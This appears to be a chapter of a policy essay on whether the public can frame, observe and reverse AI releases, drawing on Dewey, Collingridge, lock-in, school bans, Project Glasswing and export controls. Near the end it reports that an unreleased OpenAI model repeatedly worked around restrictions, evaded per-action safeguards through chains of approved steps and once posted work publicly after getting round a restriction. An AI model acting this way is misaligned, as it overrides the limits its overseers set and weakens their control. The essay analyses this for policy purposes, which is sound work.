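School officials represent the people affected reasonably well. Los Angeles voters elect the school board, and in New York the mayor has long appointed the chancellor who runs the schools. Pupils cannot vote for any of these officials. If officials stop the use of an AI tutor, some pupils will lose a tutor that was helping them, and their parents may not be able to pay for a human one.

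A district's authority is also limited to its schools. Its ban restores control of the classroom but doesn't change the chatbot. The district can't make the chatbot refuse to write a 12-year-old's essay or stop the child from asking for one on a phone at home. Students may still have to write their essays in class despite the ban.

Still, two large districts with different rules could learn something that neither would learn alone. High school students fall under the Los Angeles moratorium but outside New York's ban. If both cities tracked the same measures, such as reading scores, teachers' marking hours and how often pupils used AI at home, they could compare how each changed after September. The results would be rough because the cities differ in many other ways. Dorf and Sabel proposed roughly this when they asked local bodies to choose their own approaches and share what they found.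 It would help if Los Angeles also said what evidence would end the moratorium. Otherwise, it could last for years out of habit or disappear the next time control of the board changes.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted | What changed | How long it took | Last word | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Developer | OpenAI cancelled the release | Before release | OpenAI | Yes, whenever OpenAI chose |
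| Training pause, September–October 2026 | Developer | Training and evaluation of the top models stopped | 11 days | OpenAI | Yes, and OpenAI ended it |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Customers | The model returned for subscribers | A promise in a day, the model within a week | OpenAI | Yes: OpenAI retired it six months later |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Regulator | Service stopped, then returned with privacy and age measures | Four months to the block, four weeks to the return | The authority, subject to the courts | Yes |
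| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Regulators and governments, under public pressure | X restricted edits of real people | About three weeks | X for the software, each government for access | Yes for the software; copies of the images remain |
| State suits against OpenAI, 2026 | Attorneys general | No judgment yet | Almost four years to the October suits | The courts, unless the parties settle | Orders yes, deaths no |
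| EU powers over models, 2026 | European Commission | It can now restrict or withdraw a model | In force nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch | EU courts | Yes for hosted models, hardly for published weights |
| White House requests, 2026 | Federal executive | Fewer organisations got new models | Weeks | Unclear | Yes, privately |
| School bans, September 2026 | Organised public, through its districts | Students may not use generative AI | Almost four years | The districts | Yes, cheaply |

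OpenAI made the final decision in the three quickest cases involving its own products. The attorneys general and school districts, who had the best claim to speak for the public, intervened last. Grok is the main exception, and the harm in that case was visible, disgusting and already illegal in many places.

### Revision or repair?

A ban or a lawsuit usually comes after people have been harmed. An admirer of Dewey could see this as the democratic response he hoped for, or as the public dealing with the consequences of a decision it didn't make.

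On the favourable reading, people have to notice a harm before they can form a public and organise against it, as in Dewey's example of the blood feud. Nobody could have written a sensible school policy on ChatGPT in 2022. By 2026, Los Angeles officials had seen several years of homework since its release, and they acted on that experience.

Dewey took a similar view of courts. His 1924 essay "Logical Method and Law" described legal rules as "working hypotheses, needing to be constantly tested" by how they work out in real situations. A lawsuit is one such test, and the court can also make a company hand over documents that no user survey would uncover. If the states win, or settle on good terms, every company that later makes a chatbot for children will have to take account of the result. The alternative, having officials approve a technology before anyone has used it, is also risky, because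 they would be guessing and might well block something useful.

The less favourable reading is based on the limits of what the public can decide. The states' case depends on whether OpenAI misled people and whether its product was unsafe. A court cannot consider whether families want their children to confide in software at all, so OpenAI still decides whether to offer it. New York can ban ChatGPT from its middle schools, but only after students have already been exposed to it. Dewey also wanted people to observe a policy for as long as it was in force, and waiting until the harm is bad enough for a lawsuit falls well short of that.

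Repair also wrongly puts the work on the people harmed. A bereaved family has to show that a chatbot contributed to a death, while the company holds most of the records and can afford excellent lawyers. The company also keeps releasing new models during the case. By the time a court decides whether GPT-4o was defective, nobody will be using it, and OpenAI can say, perhaps truthfully, that the current version is much better.

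The first reading seems right about timing. Dewey did not expect people to foresee everything, and a rule made after the harm can still belong to the public. The second is right that correcting one product is not enough. Most importantly, the correction should also set terms for later releases, and the people affected should have some part in setting them. The return of GPT-4o meets neither condition. Italy's conditions bound OpenAI when ChatGPT came back, but data protection experts wrote them and they covered a narrow subject. The restrictions on Grok dealt with one abuse in one product. The school bans set terms for every chatbot, including future ones, but only inside the schools.

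A settlement of the state suits that pays the families and adds a warning label would be repair. A settlement would come much closer to what Dewey wanted if it required OpenAI to have outsiders test each new model with teenagers in mind, publish the results, and keep the model away from minors until it passed. The attorneys general could hold hearings with parents, teachers and teenagers before settling, and they would not need a new law to do so.

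## How a release becomes an accomplished fact

If the states win their case against OpenAI, a judge can change how ChatGPT treats teenagers, but can't decide whether teenagers should grow up with chatbots, because many already are. Even when the public gets its say only after a technology has spread, it can still achieve a good deal as long as the technology is easy to change.

### What counts as a fait accompli

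Late on the evening of 30 March 2003, Chicago's mayor, Richard M. Daley, sent bulldozers to Meigs Field, a small lakefront airport, where crews dug large crosses into the runway. Nobody had warned the pilots or the federal aviation authorities, and the airport never reopened. Daley was an elected mayor, and Chicago got the park he wanted there, but he had presented the city with a fait accompli. He carried out his decision before those affected could reject it, and undoing it would have been costly.

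A case that meets only one of these two conditions is something different.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| People could refuse beforehand | A trial, such as Stockholm's congestion charge | A commitment, such as a dam that voters approve |
| People could not refuse beforehand | A surprise, such as ChatGPT's flattering update | A fait accompli, such as the end of Meigs Field |

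Persuasion does not belong in the bottom row, because a customer who buys a phone after seeing an advertisement could have said no. Most innovation does not belong there either, because people who dislike a new product, such as a sandwich toaster, need never own one. Irreversible harm is a separate matter. An oil spill may do permanent damage without anyone having decided to spill the oil, while a fait accompli may be merely expensive to reverse. A fait accompli also does not require a plot. Daley planned his, but a company can produce one while sincerely hoping for a public debate.

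Chatbots are hard to place in the table because only their users can refuse them. How hard a release is to undo also changes over time, so a launch that starts as a surprise may become a fait accompli.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes the control dilemma, the classic account of why technologies become harder to control over time. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Other technologies and businesses adjust to the new one, until changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and most people now call it lock-in.

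*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why the dilemma is so hard to avoid. A technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and those same steps make it hard to change.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable; he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted societies to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He thought they should keep alternatives available, avoid decisions they could not take in small steps, and choose many small units over a few huge ones, even if they lose economies of scale. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should choose an option with low fixed costs.

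OpenAI's doctrine seems to apply this advice. Society learns from each model while the next one can still be changed, so knowledge and control should overlap. Suppose people need until time *K* to learn enough about a technology to judge it, and can change it without too much disruption until time *C*. They escape the dilemma only if *K* comes before *C*. Early release brings *K* forward because people learn by using the technology, but it also brings *C* forward because they come to depend on it. Iterative deployment therefore helps if it speeds up learning more than it speeds up dependence. OpenAI has written a great deal about the learning but very little about the dependence.

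Genus and Stirling also distinguish corrigibility from controllability. A technology is corrigible if somebody can easily correct an error in it. It is controllable if the wider society can redirect its whole development in good time and at a reasonable cost. ChatGPT is extremely corrigible, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering update within days. Its controllability is much more doubtful. Collingridge thought that trial and error required different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", and no developer has offered anything like that. Genus and Stirling complain that he never explained how to identify the affected groups or involve them, which is a serious gap in a theory of social control.

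### Dependence

Companies sometimes encourage lock-in on purpose. Widder and Hicks's *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* describes how makers and investors present a technology as inevitable and get customers to build it into their work early, often before it is ready. The further this goes, the harder it is to reverse. IBM, for example, rearranged offices to suit its computers. Widder and Hicks wrongly expected language models to disappoint, and the bubble they thought was deflating kept growing for a long time. Their point about lock-in still holds, since customers build a good product into more of their systems than a bad one.

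Businesses probably depend less on any single AI developer than it might seem. Programmers can often replace one company's model with another's without much trouble, so a business that dislikes OpenAI's terms can go to Anthropic or Google. This competition protects customers from a bad supplier, but they still can't easily give up AI and return to the staff and procedures they had before.

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how resistance to a technology company weakens as people get used to its product. The company first takes something without asking, as Google did when it photographed people's homes for Street View. Lawsuits and official inquiries drag on for years while the product becomes a normal part of life, which Zuboff calls habituation. The company makes some concessions, such as blurring a house if the owner objects, and moves on to a new version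 of the same business.

Habituation is hard to tell from learning. Many people may have stopped objecting to Street View because it turned out to be useful and did them no harm. Stockholm got some evidence of which was at work by switching off its congestion charge for several weeks before the vote. No country has tested chatbots this way by switching them off for a school term and then asking pupils and teachers whether they want them back.

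Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes a deeper change, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Suppose a school wants its pupils to argue well and buys software to mark their essays. The software is good at judging grammar and structure but can't recognise an original argument. Teachers whose results depend on the marks start to teach tidy structure. After a few years, the school takes good writing to mean tidy structure, and the software counts as a success by that standard.

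Dewey would not have minded the school changing its aims in the light of experience, as the democratic experimentalists want people to do. But nobody at this school decided on the change or compared the new aim with the old one. Reverse adaptation also weakens the evidence for the collective-choice claim. If a release changes what people want, their later satisfaction doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

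### Buildings and money

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. The data centres that run a chatbot have all of these, even though its users see none of them. OpenAI can change a model's personality overnight, but its investors will still need customers for the data centres for many years.

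Collingridge described this kind of trap in energy policy as the "hedging circle". Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers responded by using more power, and the growth seemed to prove the planners right. An AI company that has built for the demand it expects has a similar reason to put AI into every product it can. The investment also has irreversible effects. According to Widder and Hicks, plans to retire American coal plants slowed by 40 per cent, with politicians and industry lobbyists citing the need to win the "AI war".

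Voters can still interrupt this process where construction has not begun. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 midterm elections. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that investment makes AI unstoppable. However, the measures covered only the buildings, and these voters can still use the same chatbots, which run from data centres elsewhere.

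### The race after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT came out, at least two other companies were holding back chatbots. Google had announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but had not opened it to everyone, partly because a company known for reliable search results had a lot to lose from a chatbot that invented facts. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

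The restraint ended quickly after ChatGPT's launch:

- In December 2022, the New York Times reported, Google's management declared a "code red".
- On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard. A day later Microsoft, which had just agreed to put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI, launched one in its search engine Bing.
- On 14 March Anthropic released Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day.
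- On 16 March the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot, and on 21 March Google began letting the public use Bard.

All this took less than four months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

Anthropic said it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public already had was smaller. This makes sense for one company deciding alone, because one more chatbot of similar ability adds little risk. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about the full version of GPT-2. But if every company judges its own release against what its rivals have already released, the company most willing to release early influences when all the others do. OpenAI's launch therefore took away an option the public still had in November 2022, when several developers were waiting to release their models.

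Google and Anthropic had working models, and one of them might well have launched a chatbot in 2023 even if OpenAI hadn't gone first. In that case, OpenAI only brought the race forward by some months. This is a fair defence of OpenAI, but the public would have had no better chance to refuse if another company had gone first.

Collingridge expected competition to make technologies harder to control. Once rivals all assume the same future, they compete to reach it faster and stop exploring alternatives. After ChatGPT, the big companies competed to build a better general chatbot. Very few people with as much money asked whether schools, for example, might prefer something designed with teachers from the start.

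### People who would rather not

Some technologies put pressure on people who don't use them. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one job, so that each has a 10 per cent chance. One of them writes a better application with AI and doubles its weight with the employer. That candidate's chance rises to 2 in 11, about 18 per cent, while everyone else's falls to 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. As others copy, the pressure grows, and when nine of the ten use AI, the last one has a chance of only 1 in 19, about 5 per cent. Once that person uses it too, all ten are back at 10 per cent, but anyone who stops alone drops to about 5 per cent. The ten never had a chance to decide together on this result, even though each of them chose freely to use AI.

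Employers can turn this pressure into an instruction. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, CEO of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a "baseline expectation" and would count in their performance reviews, so employees probably can't refuse it for long. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work.

Governments also push for faster adoption. Britain's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, wants the country to have the fastest rate of AI adoption in the G7, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest models be in use within 30 days of their public release. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, worries that governments will copy autocracies by weakening oversight to gain speed, and thinks they don't need to. Legislatures could set broad limits in advance and let expert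 bodies decide quickly within them, subject to audit. The Pentagon's order covered only adoption, but a government that can adopt a new model within a month can act quickly when it wants to.

### Growing first and changing the law later

In "Regulatory Entrepreneurship" (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry study companies for which changing the law is a large part of the business plan. They describe how firms such as Uber and Airbnb entered markets where the law was unclear or against them, tried to grow "too big to ban", and mobilised their customers when regulators objected.

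Uber's fight in New York shows how a release becomes an accomplished fact. In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars, and the city dropped the plan within days. New York did impose a cap in August 2018, but by then the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000.

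AI companies fit the pattern only in part, because in most areas ChatGPT had no law to break. Copyright is the closest parallel. Developers trained their models on huge amounts of protected writing without asking, and authors and newspapers sued. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect American AI companies' right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the country could otherwise lose its lead over China. By then hundreds of millions of people were using models trained on the disputed texts.

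Political spending is the other way to change the law or stop it from changing. AI developers and their leading figures gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who push them.

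However, Leading the Future has a rival network, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The two fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

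After that, the networks spent more cautiously. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most of the Republicans whom either network backed. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

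On this evidence, political spending is the weakest of the ways a release might become a fait accompli. Voters disliked the product and, in some places, disliked its sponsors even more. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may still decide not to propose a bill, but that effect would be hard to prove because it would not show up in election results.

### The arithmetic of pace

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than government can respond. The Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, attributes the problem partly to citizens, who quickly adopt new tools and expect better ones soon, and partly to governments, which have become worse at adapting.

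METR's time horizons can be used to measure how quickly AI capabilities are advancing. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

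Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. Public models can already manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in those 18 months, reaching 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If Congress passed the bill tomorrow, officials would therefore be enforcing it on systems very different from the ones Congress had discussed.

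The projected growth over 18 months depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling time 10 per cent longer than 3.6 months would give growth of 23 times, and one 10 per cent shorter would give 47 times. Doubling every seven months, close to METR's earlier long-run trend, would give only about 6 times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, though the horizons of individual models were much less certain. The trend is therefore fairly solid as a description of the past, but nobody knows whether it will last another 18 months.

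The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and its draft barely addressed general-purpose models. Lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties on makers of such models applied a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Proposal to enforcement took a little over 63 months, which is enough time for nine doublings at one every seven months, or a roughly 500-fold increase.

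Although the EU's procedure is slow, lawmakers still learned from a release and changed their bill after ChatGPT appeared. A law that sets duties for any model above a certain level of risk also goes out of date more slowly than one that describes a particular product.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The "32 times" figure does not mean 32 times the effect on society. METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no formula can score. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated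 ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that in METR's latest tests, models designed new AI evaluations for the organisation's researchers, who found none of them useful. The horizons seem to be far shorter in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's measure, for tasks that the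 models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Gaps of that size are as large as the growth the trend predicts for the next 18 months.

When the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, the research group Epoch AI pointed out that billions of people were still writing their own emails, even though hardly any email takes an hour to write.

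But the measure can also understate social change. The model behind ChatGPT at its launch had a horizon of well under a minute on METR's scale, yet within weeks it had disrupted homework in schools around the world. A chatbot's charm matters more to a lonely teenager than its ability to do five months of programming. The arithmetic shows that lawmakers will face more capable systems than the ones they studied, but not how much harm or good those systems will do, which is what lawmakers most need to know.

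### Who pays for adapting

Even if gradual release gives society time to adjust, the developer seldom does the adjusting. When ChatGPT made take-home essays unreliable, teachers redesigned their assignments, usually without extra pay or time.

In October 2026 an interviewer from Politico's Decoded asked Altman how OpenAI's approach to safety differed from Anthropic's. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026), he replied that, unlike some stricter safety advocates, OpenAI believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people having agency. He said the lighter regulation OpenAI favours means accepting some harm while society works out how to be resilient. He would not want OpenAI to guarantee that nobody ever used AI for a major hack or scam, because he expects people to do vastly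 more good with it than bad. He did not count catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, among the harms to accept.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took this as an admission that everyone else should put up with the harm so that Altman and his company could be rich and powerful. That is unfair, because every society accepts some harm in return for something it values. Britain could prevent nearly all road deaths with a 10 mph speed limit, but nobody proposes one. A developer that promised no bad outcomes would either be lying or have nothing to release.

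The weak point is the word "world". Road users share both the risk and the convenience of driving, and parliaments set the speed limit. With AI, one person often gets the benefit while a stranger bears the harm. Someone who loses their savings to a cloned voice may never have used AI. Altman values people's agency, but he was defending the agency of users, and the scam victim didn't exercise any. A legislature can reasonably decide that a country will accept such losses, and Altman can recommend that it do so, but he can't make that decision on the victims' behalf.

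Faster adoption does more harm to workers. The Irish Times column, which first appeared in the Financial Times, cites the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati's comparison of two economies that end up with the same technology. In one, firms adopt AI no faster than workers can move to new jobs. In the other, firms adopt it faster, and some people never recover. The long-run statistics may look the same for both. This kind of harm happened to American textile workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, because many of them lived in the same few towns and could not get out in time.

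The column also quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought it obvious that a community should slow "undirected change" when it seems too fast. As the column points out, better training and unemployment insurance would let people tolerate faster change. But under present arrangements, taxpayers would pay for most of this. If developers paid towards retraining in proportion to the work their models replaced, they would have a reason to prefer a pace that people could manage.

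### Technologies that people gave up

If a wide release always created a fait accompli, nobody would ever withdraw a popular technology. But it does happen.

In 2010 Facebook began suggesting names for faces in users' photos. By 2021 more than a third of its daily users had opted in to face recognition. That November the company announced it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their biometric data without consent. Eleven years of use had not made the feature permanent, though Facebook's parent company, Meta, started testing face recognition again in 2024, this time to catch scammers who use celebrities' faces.

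Legislators can ban a use without banning the technology. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from using AI to infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Some firms were already selling such systems.

Even finished infrastructure can be abandoned. Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube and was ready to switch it on when the government held a referendum in November 1978. Of those who voted, 50.5 per cent were against, and the plant never produced nuclear power. Voters gave up an expensive building because they were asked before anyone depended on its electricity. Customers can abandon a product too. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small screen, went on general sale in the United States in 2014. Bystanders disliked being filmed, and Google stopped selling it to the public after less than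 a year.

Leaded petrol had become far more entrenched. American drivers could buy it from 1923, and workers at the plants that made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. For decades, the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, a scientist whom the industry paid. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field, and say that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after sales began, but ending sales could not remove the lead that children had already absorbed.

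These cases are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to reverse the arrival of chatbots, because in each one there was a substitute or few people missed what was lost. People kept their cars when they gave up leaded petrol, and Austrians got their electricity from somewhere else. Facebook's users lost name suggestions but kept their photographs. Glass failed so early that hardly anyone had come to rely on it.

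A determined government could probably still ban AI companions for children, or AI that marks exams, without much disruption. Companies would lose some revenue, and most adults would not notice. Giving up general-purpose language models would be harder, because so many people use them for so many things and nobody can take back the model weights that developers have already published.

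## Whether the alternatives would be more democratic

While a model is still in the laboratory, its developer can choose an alternative to gradual release without having to withdraw anything. The developer could keep the model secret and then release it all at once, give it only to selected organisations, or wait for a public body to approve it. A government, or the companies together, could also call a moratorium. Whether any of these would be more democratic than gradual release depends on who would frame, observe and revise the trial.

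### Secret development and sudden release

Most Americans learned that their country had an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that an American plane had dropped one on Hiroshima. By then, the government had already made the most important decision about the bomb. In June, a group of scientists on the project had urged the government to demonstrate it to the world before using it, but their report was secret too.

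Developers who defend gradual release worry about a similar danger, and this is the best part of their case. Suppose OpenAI had kept every model since GPT-2 to itself and then launched its strongest one in late 2026. Schools, employers and courts would have had to deal in a week with changes they have in fact had four years to get used to, and no legislator would have had any experience of the technology. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and secrecy makes them more likely. Delaying a release can be undemocratic for the same reason if the company keeps building in the meantime.

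A company can tell people about a model without releasing it. It could publish test results, let journalists and teachers watch the model work, and answer questions from a parliamentary committee. People would learn less this way than by using the model every day, but they would learn it before anyone depended on the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did part of this in April 2026, after it trained a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old.

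The company decided against a general release. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

The first results came after 45 days. Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the hard part was now repairing them. By its count, the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had repaired only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so more repairs were probably on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

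The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". It is hard to disagree, because if Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, attackers would have got it on the same day as the people repairing the software.

Glasswing was weak as a democratic procedure, however, because Anthropic alone chose the partners and the purpose. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complain that it included no trade union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation. A union could have helped decide which systems to protect first, for example whether hospitals should come before banks, even though it could not have repaired a web browser. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Glasswing as a useful precedent but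 warns that it lets a few private actors decide who can prepare for an attack.

Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes expanding Glasswing into a self-regulatory body for the whole industry, without waiting for Congress. This would stop one company from deciding alone, but the companies would still regulate themselves.

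Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing an unfixed flaw tells attackers where to look. In the software industry, whoever finds a flaw usually makes it public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. The public gets the evidence late, but on a date that doesn't depend on whether the finding embarrasses anyone. A restricted release could follow a similar rule, with a fixed date for publishing what the selected users found and an outside body to decide on any extension.

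No such rule governed the end of this one. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic may well have finished its safeguards in between, and Fable 5 did pass some requests to a weaker model. But outsiders had no say in whether the safeguards were enough.

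### What staff learn before anyone else

Leading laboratories also have models that only their own staff use. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, unavailable to the public, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane.

This gap further weakens the collective-choice claim, because even people who use the best public model are judging a weaker system than the ones companies already use for research. It also makes release less gradual for the public. If the length of task that internal models can manage doubles three times between public releases, the public sees an eightfold increase all at once, while staff see it in three smaller steps.

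The model that disproved the conjecture was the long-task model whose failures OpenAI described in July. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. The company's safeguards checked actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then built a new monitoring system and tested it by recreating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and the company judged the ones it missed to be minor.

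OpenAI counted the episode as a success for iterative deployment, although it found the fault, fixed it and checked the fix without releasing the model to the public. A company can justify a general release as a way to learn about safety only if it can point to things its staff cannot discover on their own, such as what fraudsters will try or how a lonely 14-year-old talks to a chatbot.

Internal use can affect outsiders too. In one incident, a model that OpenAI had not released got round a restriction and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already built on the method. The method was a good one and no harm came of it. Still, if deployment begins when employees get a model, as in OpenAI's own scheme, the public may have an interest in the model from that day.

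### Approval by a public body

A public body could decide whether to allow each AI system's release, as drug regulators do with new medicines. It could demand evidence, it would have no products to sell, and its officials would answer to politicians voters can remove. The people affected would also know where and when to object.

The United States came close to this in June 2026, using its export rules. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).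 About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

An elected government had therefore stopped a release within days and changed its mind within three weeks, far faster than a court could have. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so people could not judge either decision properly. The order may also have done some harm. Security leaders objected in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that limiting access put defenders at a disadvantage. Anthropic said the government should be able to block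 unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The voluntary review that the White House drew up that summer was no more open. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public did not know which models the review covered, what the thresholds were or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Officials may have security reasons to hide how they test a model for dangerous abilities, but they seem to have less reason to hide which companies get early access, since that access is also a commercial advantage.

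Even a well-designed body might be too cautious, because officials who approve a harmful product may lose their jobs, while few people notice if a useful one arrives a year late. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration because patients were dying while they waited for drugs. The agency introduced faster procedures for life-threatening illnesses, and activists who had fought for a say in government drug trials later won seats on the committees that planned them.

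An AI regulator could give seats to teachers, unions and patients' groups from the start. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac goes further and proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens govern the algorithms of the big online platforms. Aytac prefers this to ordinary state regulation because it limits the companies' power without giving too much to governments. Such a board could also review AI releases, though it would need its own technical staff to avoid relying on the developer's.

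### A moratorium

In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. The Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council stopped the riskier experiments for three months and later extended the ban. A board of local residents, none of whom did such research, spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the work under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council put the recommendation into law the following month. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

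This moratorium comes closer to Dewey's standard than any AI release so far, because residents heard the evidence, set the conditions and could have said no. But the council had an easier job than an AI regulator would. It knew where the laboratories were, and the two universities involved, Harvard and MIT, could not easily leave.

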